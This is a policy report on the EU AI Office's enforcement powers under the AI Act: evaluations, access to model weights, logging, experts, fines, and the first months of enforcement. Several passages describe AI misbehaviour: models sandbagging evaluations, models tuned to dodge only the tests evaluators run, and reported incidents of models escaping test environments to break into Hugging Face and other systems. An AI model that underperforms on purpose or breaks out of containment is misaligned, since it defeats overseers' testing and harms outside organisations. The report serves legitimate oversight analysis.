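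The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Act adds a more formal option, the structured dialogue, which the Office may open, but does not have to, before it requests information, access to a model or measures. Before an evaluation, this dialogue covers the company's internal testing, safeguards and other steps to reduce systemic risk, so a company with good answers may avoid the evaluation.

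### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The additional information matters most for providers that have not signed the Code, since they have not promised to write a Model Report. The Commission can still ask them what they tested and why they considered the result acceptable. A provider may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

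The Commission can also request information that the scientific panel needs for its tasks, if the panel asks for it. Any other request must be made to assess compliance. Article 91 does not give the Commission a separate ground to investigate a risk, but this is unlikely to limit its requests. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so almost any question about such a risk is also a question about compliance.

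According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a "simple" request, but not for leaving it unanswered. A company that left a request unanswered under the AI Act would risk a fine, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

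### The grounds for an evaluation

Documents can show that a test went wrong, but they often can't show what the model would have done in a better test. Suppose the company in the invented cyber case answers the Commission's request on 14 April 2027, and its records show that faulty tools spoilt ten of the 100 attacks. The model completed 47 of the other 90. At the same rate, it would have completed about five of the ten, for a total of 52, above the company's threshold of 50. The AI Office would have to run the attacks again to find out how many the model can complete with working tools.

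Article 92, in the European Commission's official text, lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model to check its provider's compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without first requesting documents or receiving a qualified alert. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents the alert as a condition, which makes the power look narrower than it is.

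CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response to the Commission's draft rules from a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked the Commission to clarify that access to a model is "a measure of last resort". The Act already sets a similar limit on compliance checks, but the restriction would be new for systemic risk, and would be harmful if the Office had to wait for documents while criminals were using the model.

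The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model on either ground. It does not need the Board's agreement, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. In the cyber case, the Office would probably choose the systemic-risk ground, because it wants to know how dangerous the model is. The same test results could also show that the company's own evaluation fell short of Article 55.

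### What access the Commission can demand

Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to a model through APIs, the interfaces other programs use to send a model requests and receive its answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 ("the procedural regulation") sets out the details. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, accepted comments until 9 April and adopted the final text on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

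To obtain access, the Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. Under Article 92, the request must also state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusing. The decision may set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many queries it must handle at once.

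These requirements can determine whether an evaluation is feasible. In the cyber case, the AI Office might want to run each of the 100 attacks five times, because criminals can usually try again. If each run takes two hours, the 500 runs need 1,000 hours. The test would take about six weeks if the company allowed only one run at a time, but just over two days if it allowed 20.

The access itself "shall be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Besides APIs and source code, it can include:

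- internal access to the model;
- the model's weights, or parameters, with which evaluators can study how the model arrives at an answer or train it further to remove its refusals;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model, where evaluators could check that they are testing the same model and filters that customers use;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running.

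The Commission's access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the regulation does not limit it to that. The Commission can demand the deepest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe for external evaluators. By contrast, the companies in the 2025 comparison reported giving outsiders little more than the ability to send requests and read answers.

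The case for giving evaluators access to more than a model's answers is strongest when the model might deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the draft, cites the evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR warned that its setup was not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. An evaluator who sees only the answers has little chance of telling a model that can't break into a network from one that can but deliberately fails. Access to the weights gives evaluators more ways to look for the difference, though no method yet detects sandbagging reliably.

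Companies and their associations objected to the reference to employees. The business association AI & Partners said the draft set an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication that quoted the draft at length. The objection is reasonable, since one company may let hundreds of engineers handle the weights and another only ten. AI & Partners instead proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". CCIA Europe argued that APIs should be the preferred method and that the draft seemed to leave the list of other means open-ended.

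The final text met these objections only in part. It added the rule that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a company can argue against handing over its source code for a test that needs only an API. But the Commission kept employee-level access and did not make APIs the default. The words "not limited to" also made explicit that the provision is open-ended, as CCIA Europe had suspected.

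A company must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. This rule does not appear in the detailed accounts of the draft in PPC Land's coverage and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, so it was probably added late. It would presumably cover a low cap on requests, an account that stops working every night or a contract that forbids certain tests.

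It may also help when the model refuses requests during an evaluation. Uuk wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of the model with and without safeguards. The final text mentions neither. But the AI Office could argue that refusals impede an evaluation of the model's capabilities, and it can name the version it wants in the access decision. A company that has only a version with safeguards might reply that it can't be made to build another. If the Office had access to the weights, its own experts could then try to remove the refusals.

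A company that considers an access decision excessive can challenge it in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties a challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it. AI & Partners had complained that the draft offered no way to contest the terms before complying, and the final text doesn't add one. A special appeal would have given every company an easy way to delay an evaluation, which matters because new models appear every few months. But if a court annulled the decision a year later, the Commission's experts would still know what they had learned from the access.

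Security is the more practical worry. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and every additional place that holds a copy is another target. The regulation refers to access to the weights but does not require the company to send them anywhere, so the Commission could agree to work on the company's hardware. CCIA Europe wanted a strong cybersecurity provision for the Commission and its experts, modelled on the EU's data protection law. The final text instead extends Article 78(2) of the Act to the experts. That article already requires authorities to have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures.

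### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a company to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this power because a company that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. In the cyber case, the company could see which attacks the AI Office was trying and train the model to refuse to help with those, even though it would still help with similar ones.

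CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop the power. Companies use logs to detect intruders, and Article 55 requires them to protect their models against theft. Switching off the logs could also break rules that other regulators enforce, such as those on data protection. The association suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments instead.

Both sides describe a real danger, and a sensible access decision could address both. The company could keep recording who logs in, from where and how much data leaves its servers, but not what the evaluators ask or what the model answers. It could also set up a separate copy of the model for the evaluation, so that its normal monitoring of other users continues. The words "to the extent necessary" should lead the Commission to favour such arrangements. The draft would have let the Commission require companies to "disable and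 remove" logging measures. The final text drops "and remove", which makes it easier to turn the measures on again afterwards.

Without the company's logs, the Commission's records may be the only evidence of what happened in the tests. If a fine depended on the results, the company would want to check whether the attacks had been fair and the scores correct. It has a right to see the documents that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, but not the Commission's internal documents. The Commission would be wise to put the full test records in the part of the file that the company's experts can read, because a court may be reluctant to uphold a fine based on a test that nobody outside the Commission can examine.

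### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can run an evaluation with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run it on its behalf. Unlike with the external evaluators under the Code, the company neither chooses these experts nor negotiates their access.

The Commission can find experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, which it can also use to set up a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the service through public procurement, which probably suits large testing organisations best. A standing list or a panel member would be quickest in an urgent case, since a new call or tender could take months.

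CCIA Europe objected to the direct appointment of panel members. It argued that the Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations, and that members who warn the AI Office about risks may not be impartial testers. The legal argument is weak, because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "from the scientific panel". The concern about impartiality is more reasonable. A panel member who had spent two weeks drafting the alert in the cyber case would have some reason to hope for a score above 50. The regulation does not bar her from running the tests, but the Commission could easily appoint someone who had not worked on the alert.

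Appointed experts must meet the criteria for panel members in Article 68(2), including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. To judge this, the procedural regulation requires the Commission to take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the company under evaluation or any other provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

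The draft had a look-back period of 12 months, so the words "at least" allow the Commission to go further back. But the Commission only has to take these ties into account, and none of them automatically excludes an expert. The Commission could still appoint an organisation that had worked for the company as an external evaluator under the Code six months earlier and tested the same model. Its staff would know the model well, but they would also be checking their own work if the company had relied on their results.

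It is unclear how an earlier appointment by the Commission affects independence from companies. It could count in an expert's favour, as a sign that the Commission trusts them, or against them, because they may know a competitor's secrets. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft let one expert evaluate several competing providers, and the wording may be a response.

Uuk considered the draft's test weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts from its committees if they have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the preceding five years. Uuk also pointed out that a test focused on contracts misses research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards. The final regulation partly addresses this criticism by requiring appointed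 experts to complete the same declaration of interests as panel members, which covers five years and includes research support. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish these declarations.

Stricter rules would shrink the pool of eligible experts, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for or with its makers. Uuk therefore proposed disregarding past ties until 2 August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert, and the Commission would weigh older ties, up to three years back, only if they were with the company under evaluation. Uuk also wanted experts to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a provider. The Commission did not adopt this waiting period, although it would not have shrunk the pool of current candidates much and would have addressed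 the temptation to be lenient toward a company an expert hopes to join the following year.

The company can object to an expert, which the draft had not formally allowed. It may submit reasoned observations that the expert does not meet the criteria, for example because of ties to a competitor that the Commission had not known about. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, which is a high standard. An objection does not suspend the evaluation, so a company can't use it to gain time. The regulation does not expressly require the Commission to tell the company who the experts are, but the company needs to know this to use its right to object.

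The Commission may also end an expert's appointment if a change in their circumstances raises serious doubts about their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information.

### Measures after an evaluation, or without one

Suppose the appointed experts rerun the 100 attacks with working tools and the model completes 58. The Commission can now use the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

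- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Only a request for mitigation under point (b) requires a prior evaluation. Read literally, the provision would allow the Commission to have a model withdrawn without testing it, but not to request a better filter without an evaluation. A withdrawal must still be necessary and appropriate, which the Commission would struggle to show if it had not tested the model and a filter might have been enough. Withdrawal without an evaluation makes more sense when a company refuses access, or when an attack has already shown beyond doubt what the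 model can do.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test models and assess systemic risk. If the new tests had confirmed the company's score of 47, the model might be safe enough, but the company would still have tested it with faulty tools. The Commission could fine the company for breaching Article 55, but Article 93 gives it no clear power to request better testing for the next model. It would have to rely on the threat of a fine, or on the company agreeing in informal talks to improve its testing.

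In the actual example, the model's score of 58 is well above the company's own threshold. That would probably amount to a serious and substantiated concern, and the Commission could request the strong safeguards that the company's Framework prescribes for the upper cyber tier. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request for measures.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. This can put safeguards in place within weeks, while a dispute over a fine may last years. But if the Commission accepts vague promises, nobody can later tell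 whether the company kept them. In the cyber case, a useful commitment would restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted users, set a deadline for doing so, and specify how the Office will check.

If a company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to treat the breach as a failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 or fine the company for the original infringement.

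### Interim measures

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for an evaluation and a dialogue. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures also require a prima facie finding of an infringement, so the Commission can't use them against a dangerous model whose maker has followed every rule. It would have to request a restriction on such a model under Article 93.

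CCIA Europe argued that this power is unlawful. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and according to the association, EU law provides for interim measures of this kind against AI systems but not against general-purpose models. This is probably its strongest objection. The Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an order to take a model off the market before those proceedings have begun is hard to describe as a detail of either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request the same result. But it is then unclear why it needs a second power, and the final text kept that power without explaining why.

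The association also complained that companies would have no right to be heard before an interim measure. This objection is weaker, because Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation to providers of general-purpose models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under Article 18, an authority must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to comment first. If urgency makes this impossible, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. These rights apply even if the procedural regulation doesn't repeat them.

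Uuk supported interim measures and wanted the Commission to confirm that they cover models already on the market and to allow them after proceedings have begun. The final text does neither. The first omission probably makes little difference, because the Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use, which includes continued supply. The second could matter if a danger emerged during a long investigation. The Commission would then have to rely on a request under Article 93, and any fine for ignoring it would come later.

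An order cannot recall a model once the company has published its weights, because anyone may have copied them. CCIA Europe raised the same problem when it warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million unless the provider's turnover exceeds €500 million, in which case the 3% limit applies.

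| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of it. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for small companies, but every fine must be proportionate. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. This assumes that the parent's turnover counts, but Article 101 refers only to the provider's. The 3% rate is lower than the 6% in the EU's law on online platforms and the 4% in its data protection law.

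The same maximum applies whether a company infringes the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, fails to comply with a measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such figure. He may have taken it from Article 99, which sets that ceiling for giving incorrect information to national authorities and certification bodies.

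For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the lower ceiling would reduce the maximum fine for refusing access from €1.5 billion to €500 million. That would weaken the system of evaluations, because a company that knew its model would fail could refuse to let the Commission test it and face a maximum fine only a third as large. With a single ceiling, the maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for the underlying infringement, though the Commission may still find it harder to prove that infringement without access to the model.

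Refusing access for a year may still cost a company less than it would under other EU laws. Article 101 and the procedural regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which typically accumulate for each day a company fails to comply. But neither text says when the Commission can impose them or how high they can be. Uuk pointed out this omission in the draft regulation, and it remains in the final version. An implementing regulation arguably couldn't create a penalty that the Act does not define. The Commission can still increase a fine if the infringement lasts longer. It could also adopt a new access decision and fine the company again for defying that one.

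The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. In the cyber case, the company probably did not know that its tools were faulty, so the Commission would have to decide whether it should have noticed. If the company's own engineers had reported the errors before the release, the Commission would have a strong case.

When it sets a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the company has made under Article 93 or the Code. Signatories hope that their commitments will reduce their fines, but Article 101 does not specify whether commitments lower a fine or raise it. A company that had promised rigorous tests and then ignored known faults might not deserve a reduction. The Court of Justice can review the fine in full and may cancel, lower or raise it.

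### From preliminary findings to a decision

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) gives the minimum in the draft regulation as 14 days. CCIA Europe had called that disproportionately tight and wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases. Three weeks is short for a company that wants to repeat 500 test runs and have outside experts analyse them, but the company can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline expires.

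The response may not exceed 50 pages. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive this limit, but time is likely to constrain companies more than length. Each page can hold up to 4,700 characters, so 50 pages can contain as much text as a short book, and annexes that contain only evidence don't count.

The company can read the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file without redactions, except for confidential and internal documents of the authorities. The Commission must know their names in advance, and they must accept its terms and may not pass the contents on to the company. CCIA Europe feared that this access would expose source code and trade secrets, including those of companies that had only supplied evidence. The Commission kept the arrangement, which lets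 it withhold particularly sensitive documents in exceptional cases.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them, for example if the company gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The draft allowed this "at any time". The final text omits those words, but it doesn't set a deadline or limit the Commission to the reasons it lists. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to publish the result of an evaluation, so a hospital may never learn whether the model in the cyber case passed the Commission's tests. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish summaries without trade secrets.

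The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continues, the day it ends. The five years start again if the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. Other investigative steps may also restart the period, because the list is not exhaustive. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time when the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice. If the infringement in the cyber case ended on 30 June 2027, the Commission would have until the end of June 2032. A request for documents on 1 March 2031 would extend this to March 2036, and no further request could extend it beyond June 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

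## How the powers were used in the first months of enforcement

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had publicly used only the power to request information. It had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92, no request for measures and no fine. The power to request information was itself new, since in the spring the Commission could not oblige a company to answer its questions.

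### Access by consent

The spring's main dispute concerned Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had given it only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model without getting access. The British AI Security Institute was the only authority that had tested Mythos directly. It has no regulation to enforce and depends on companies' agreement.

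OpenAI approached the Commission on its own initiative. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse quotes Osborne as saying the aim was to make sure that European institutions and utilities "are properly defended". Defending them is a different purpose from checking whether OpenAI had properly assessed the model's risks. A company that offers access for defence can also choose which version to provide and when to end access.

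The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided whether the access would be used by the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, or the Commission department to which the Office belongs. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such a model out of the wrong hands, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, gave no specifics.

Anthropic may not have refused access to Mythos. Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested it. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee that her office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access to the model, but that its own analysis had found "significant capabilities". Without access, that analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic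 and others had reported about the model.

The Commission used only informal talks in these months. Regnier said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". Agence Europe reported that by June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the model. This may have met the most urgent need, preparing Europe's defences, but ENISA does not supervise Anthropic under the AI Act.

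Even in August, the Commission's right to demand access would have depended on whether Anthropic had placed Mythos on the EU market. A limited release can be enough, because the Act does not require the model to be on sale to everyone. But at least one selected partner would have had to receive it in the EU.

### The first requests for information

On 30 July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement and new ways to report a company. People who work with providers can use a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. The whistleblower tool could matter a great deal for risk assessments, because an engineer who knows that faulty tools spoilt a test can now tell the AI Office, which might never learn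 of it from a Model Report.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to an Agence Europe headline linked in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. If the Code's chairs were right to expect 5 to 15 such providers, at least half of the recipients received only the general questions.

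Mätzler had found the Office "very cooperative" before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted the necessary documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

Soares reports that the requests focused on how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data. A provider that has not signed the Code could answer that it uses no external testers, and the Office would have to decide whether the provider's internal tests were good enough.

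The companies' answers are not public. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called such requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". A written answer gives the Office the company's own account of its tests, which the Office still has to verify. But a request to 30 companies lets officials compare the answers, and a provider that does much less than its competitors should stand out.

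### The containment incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Google reported a similar incident on 18 September.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and turned to formal requests. The risk of a fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to check a formal answer more carefully than a voluntary one.

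The number of rounds of requests is unclear from the press reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that she did not name any company there. The three topics match those Soares described in September, so she was probably referring to the August requests, in which the Office had already asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

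More specific questions followed a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss-of-control incidents, the "monitorability" of models (how easily people can follow what a model is doing and why), and recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing more capable versions of themselves). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They also feared that many incidents went unreported, and said that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended.

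After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says it asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

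The question about every instance addresses the experts' fear that incidents go unreported, for which there was already some evidence. Soares writes that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. If a company does not report an incident, a formal question backed by the threat of a fine is one of the few ways the Office can uncover it.

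OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, argued that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, which advises the Commission.

The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. The AI Office told members about its enforcement work and the subjects it wanted scientific advice on, and invited them to suggest others. Until then, the panel's role in enforcement had therefore been to advise on questions the Office chose to send it.

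### Plans for formal investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, they could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson did not confirm the investigations but said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. That statement makes it very unlikely that the Commission had ordered an evaluation of either company's models.

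Opening proceedings could lead to a fine, and the Commission does not have to evaluate a model first. In these cases, an evaluation might add less than it would in the hypothetical cyber case. After an escape, the Commission mainly needs to know what safeguards the company had, what its staff knew and when, and how it responded. Records and interviews are better evidence of this than another test of the model.

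An evaluation would be more useful for checking what has changed since. If a company replied that its new test environment was secure, the Commission could ask for access to the infrastructure as well as the model and have its experts examine both. The Commission would then depend much less on the company's word.

The timing could also complicate a fine. The Hugging Face incident took place in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the article on fines did not. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weaknesses in OpenAI's risk assessment continued after that date, which may be another reason to ask what the company has changed.

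### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

A more basic objection is that the Act may not have applied to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exception. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not offered that model to anyone.

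Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Its drafters had not foreseen models escaping from tests, and Scannell considered it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service, and an escape during a test involves neither step.

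An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The official's argument makes sense as policy, but the Act's text gives it weak support. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, which determines what risks a provider has to deal with once the Act applies. A model reaches the market only when someone supplies it, and an escaped model has not been supplied to anyone. The comparison with a virus is also awkward for the Commission, because laboratories have to follow safety rules even before a virus escapes, and the official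 had just said that the Commission would not enforce the Act at the equivalent stage of a model's development.

The Commission made a better argument in a statement to Tech Policy Press, saying that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this, because it requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The recitals of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* expressly include development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so they would find it hard to argue that they never expected to manage risks during development.

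The two statements can be reconciled for a model that the company later releases, because the company should have managed the model's risks throughout development and the Commission can examine how it did so once the model is on the market. They are much harder to reconcile for a model that the company never releases. On Scannell's reading, a company could avoid the Act's duties for a model by cancelling its release after an accident. A company would be more likely to do that after a serious accident, so the Act would miss the most serious failures while covering minor ones in released models.

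Andrš argues that models that companies use only internally may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 partly supports this view. It exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which suggests that lawmakers did not want internal use to become a loophole for the most capable models. However, a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2(8) makes no exception for models with systemic risk.

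The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data on whether it meets the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend to run a trial of that kind, so the Commission will probably not get far by arguing that a test qualifies because it reached the systems of real companies.

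The Commission may be able to avoid most of the dispute by basing its case on the models OpenAI and Anthropic already have on the EU market, whose risks they must assess and mitigate, and using the incident only as evidence. If a company developed its released models with the same methods as an unreleased one, and the same security team protected them, the unreleased model's escape is also evidence about the released models. The Commission's question about changes to the companies' risk assessment would fit this approach. If a model already on the market took part in an incident, the exemption, which applies only before release, would not cover that model's testing.

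People familiar with the Commission's plans described a bolder theory to Bloomberg, in which the incidents themselves could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A decision on that basis would almost certainly end up in court, and it would also settle the question for companies other than these two. Before the incidents, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had warned researchers inside and outside the EU that the Act's research exceptions do not protect all of their work.

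Even if the Commission wins, its strongest remedies are poorly suited to these incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing a restriction on a model can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Withdrawal from the market has no effect on a model that was never on the market. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code, and clarifying what mitigation the Commission can require. One example was restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. This would address the danger directly, but the Commission could request it only after an evaluation under Article 92.

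### Staff and technical help

The AI Office has a small team for this work. In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 27 September, the New York Times put the unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), so the unit had not visibly grown in the first weeks of enforcement.

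In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety part of the Code supported a proposal for far more staff, with 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. With 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk, a unit of 40 has roughly three to eight people for each provider, and a unit of 100 would have about seven to twenty. Fewer are available in practice, because the unit also writes guidance, supports the scientific panel and follows new research. One evaluation with several hundred test runs could occupy a provider's entire share of the unit's staff for weeks.

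The chairs thought recruitment was as much of a problem as the number of posts. They pointed to the British AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly, pays technical experts well above usual government salaries, hires quickly, and has recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs also complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments, because its staff constantly had urgent deadlines. This may have improved since. In November 2026 the Office presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum.

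LaCasse cites an April 2026 Politico report that people inside the AI Office considered it understaffed and too low in the Commission's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. Even with more staff, the Office might know how to respond to a dangerous model released on a Friday evening but still have to wait for senior officials to approve a binding decision.

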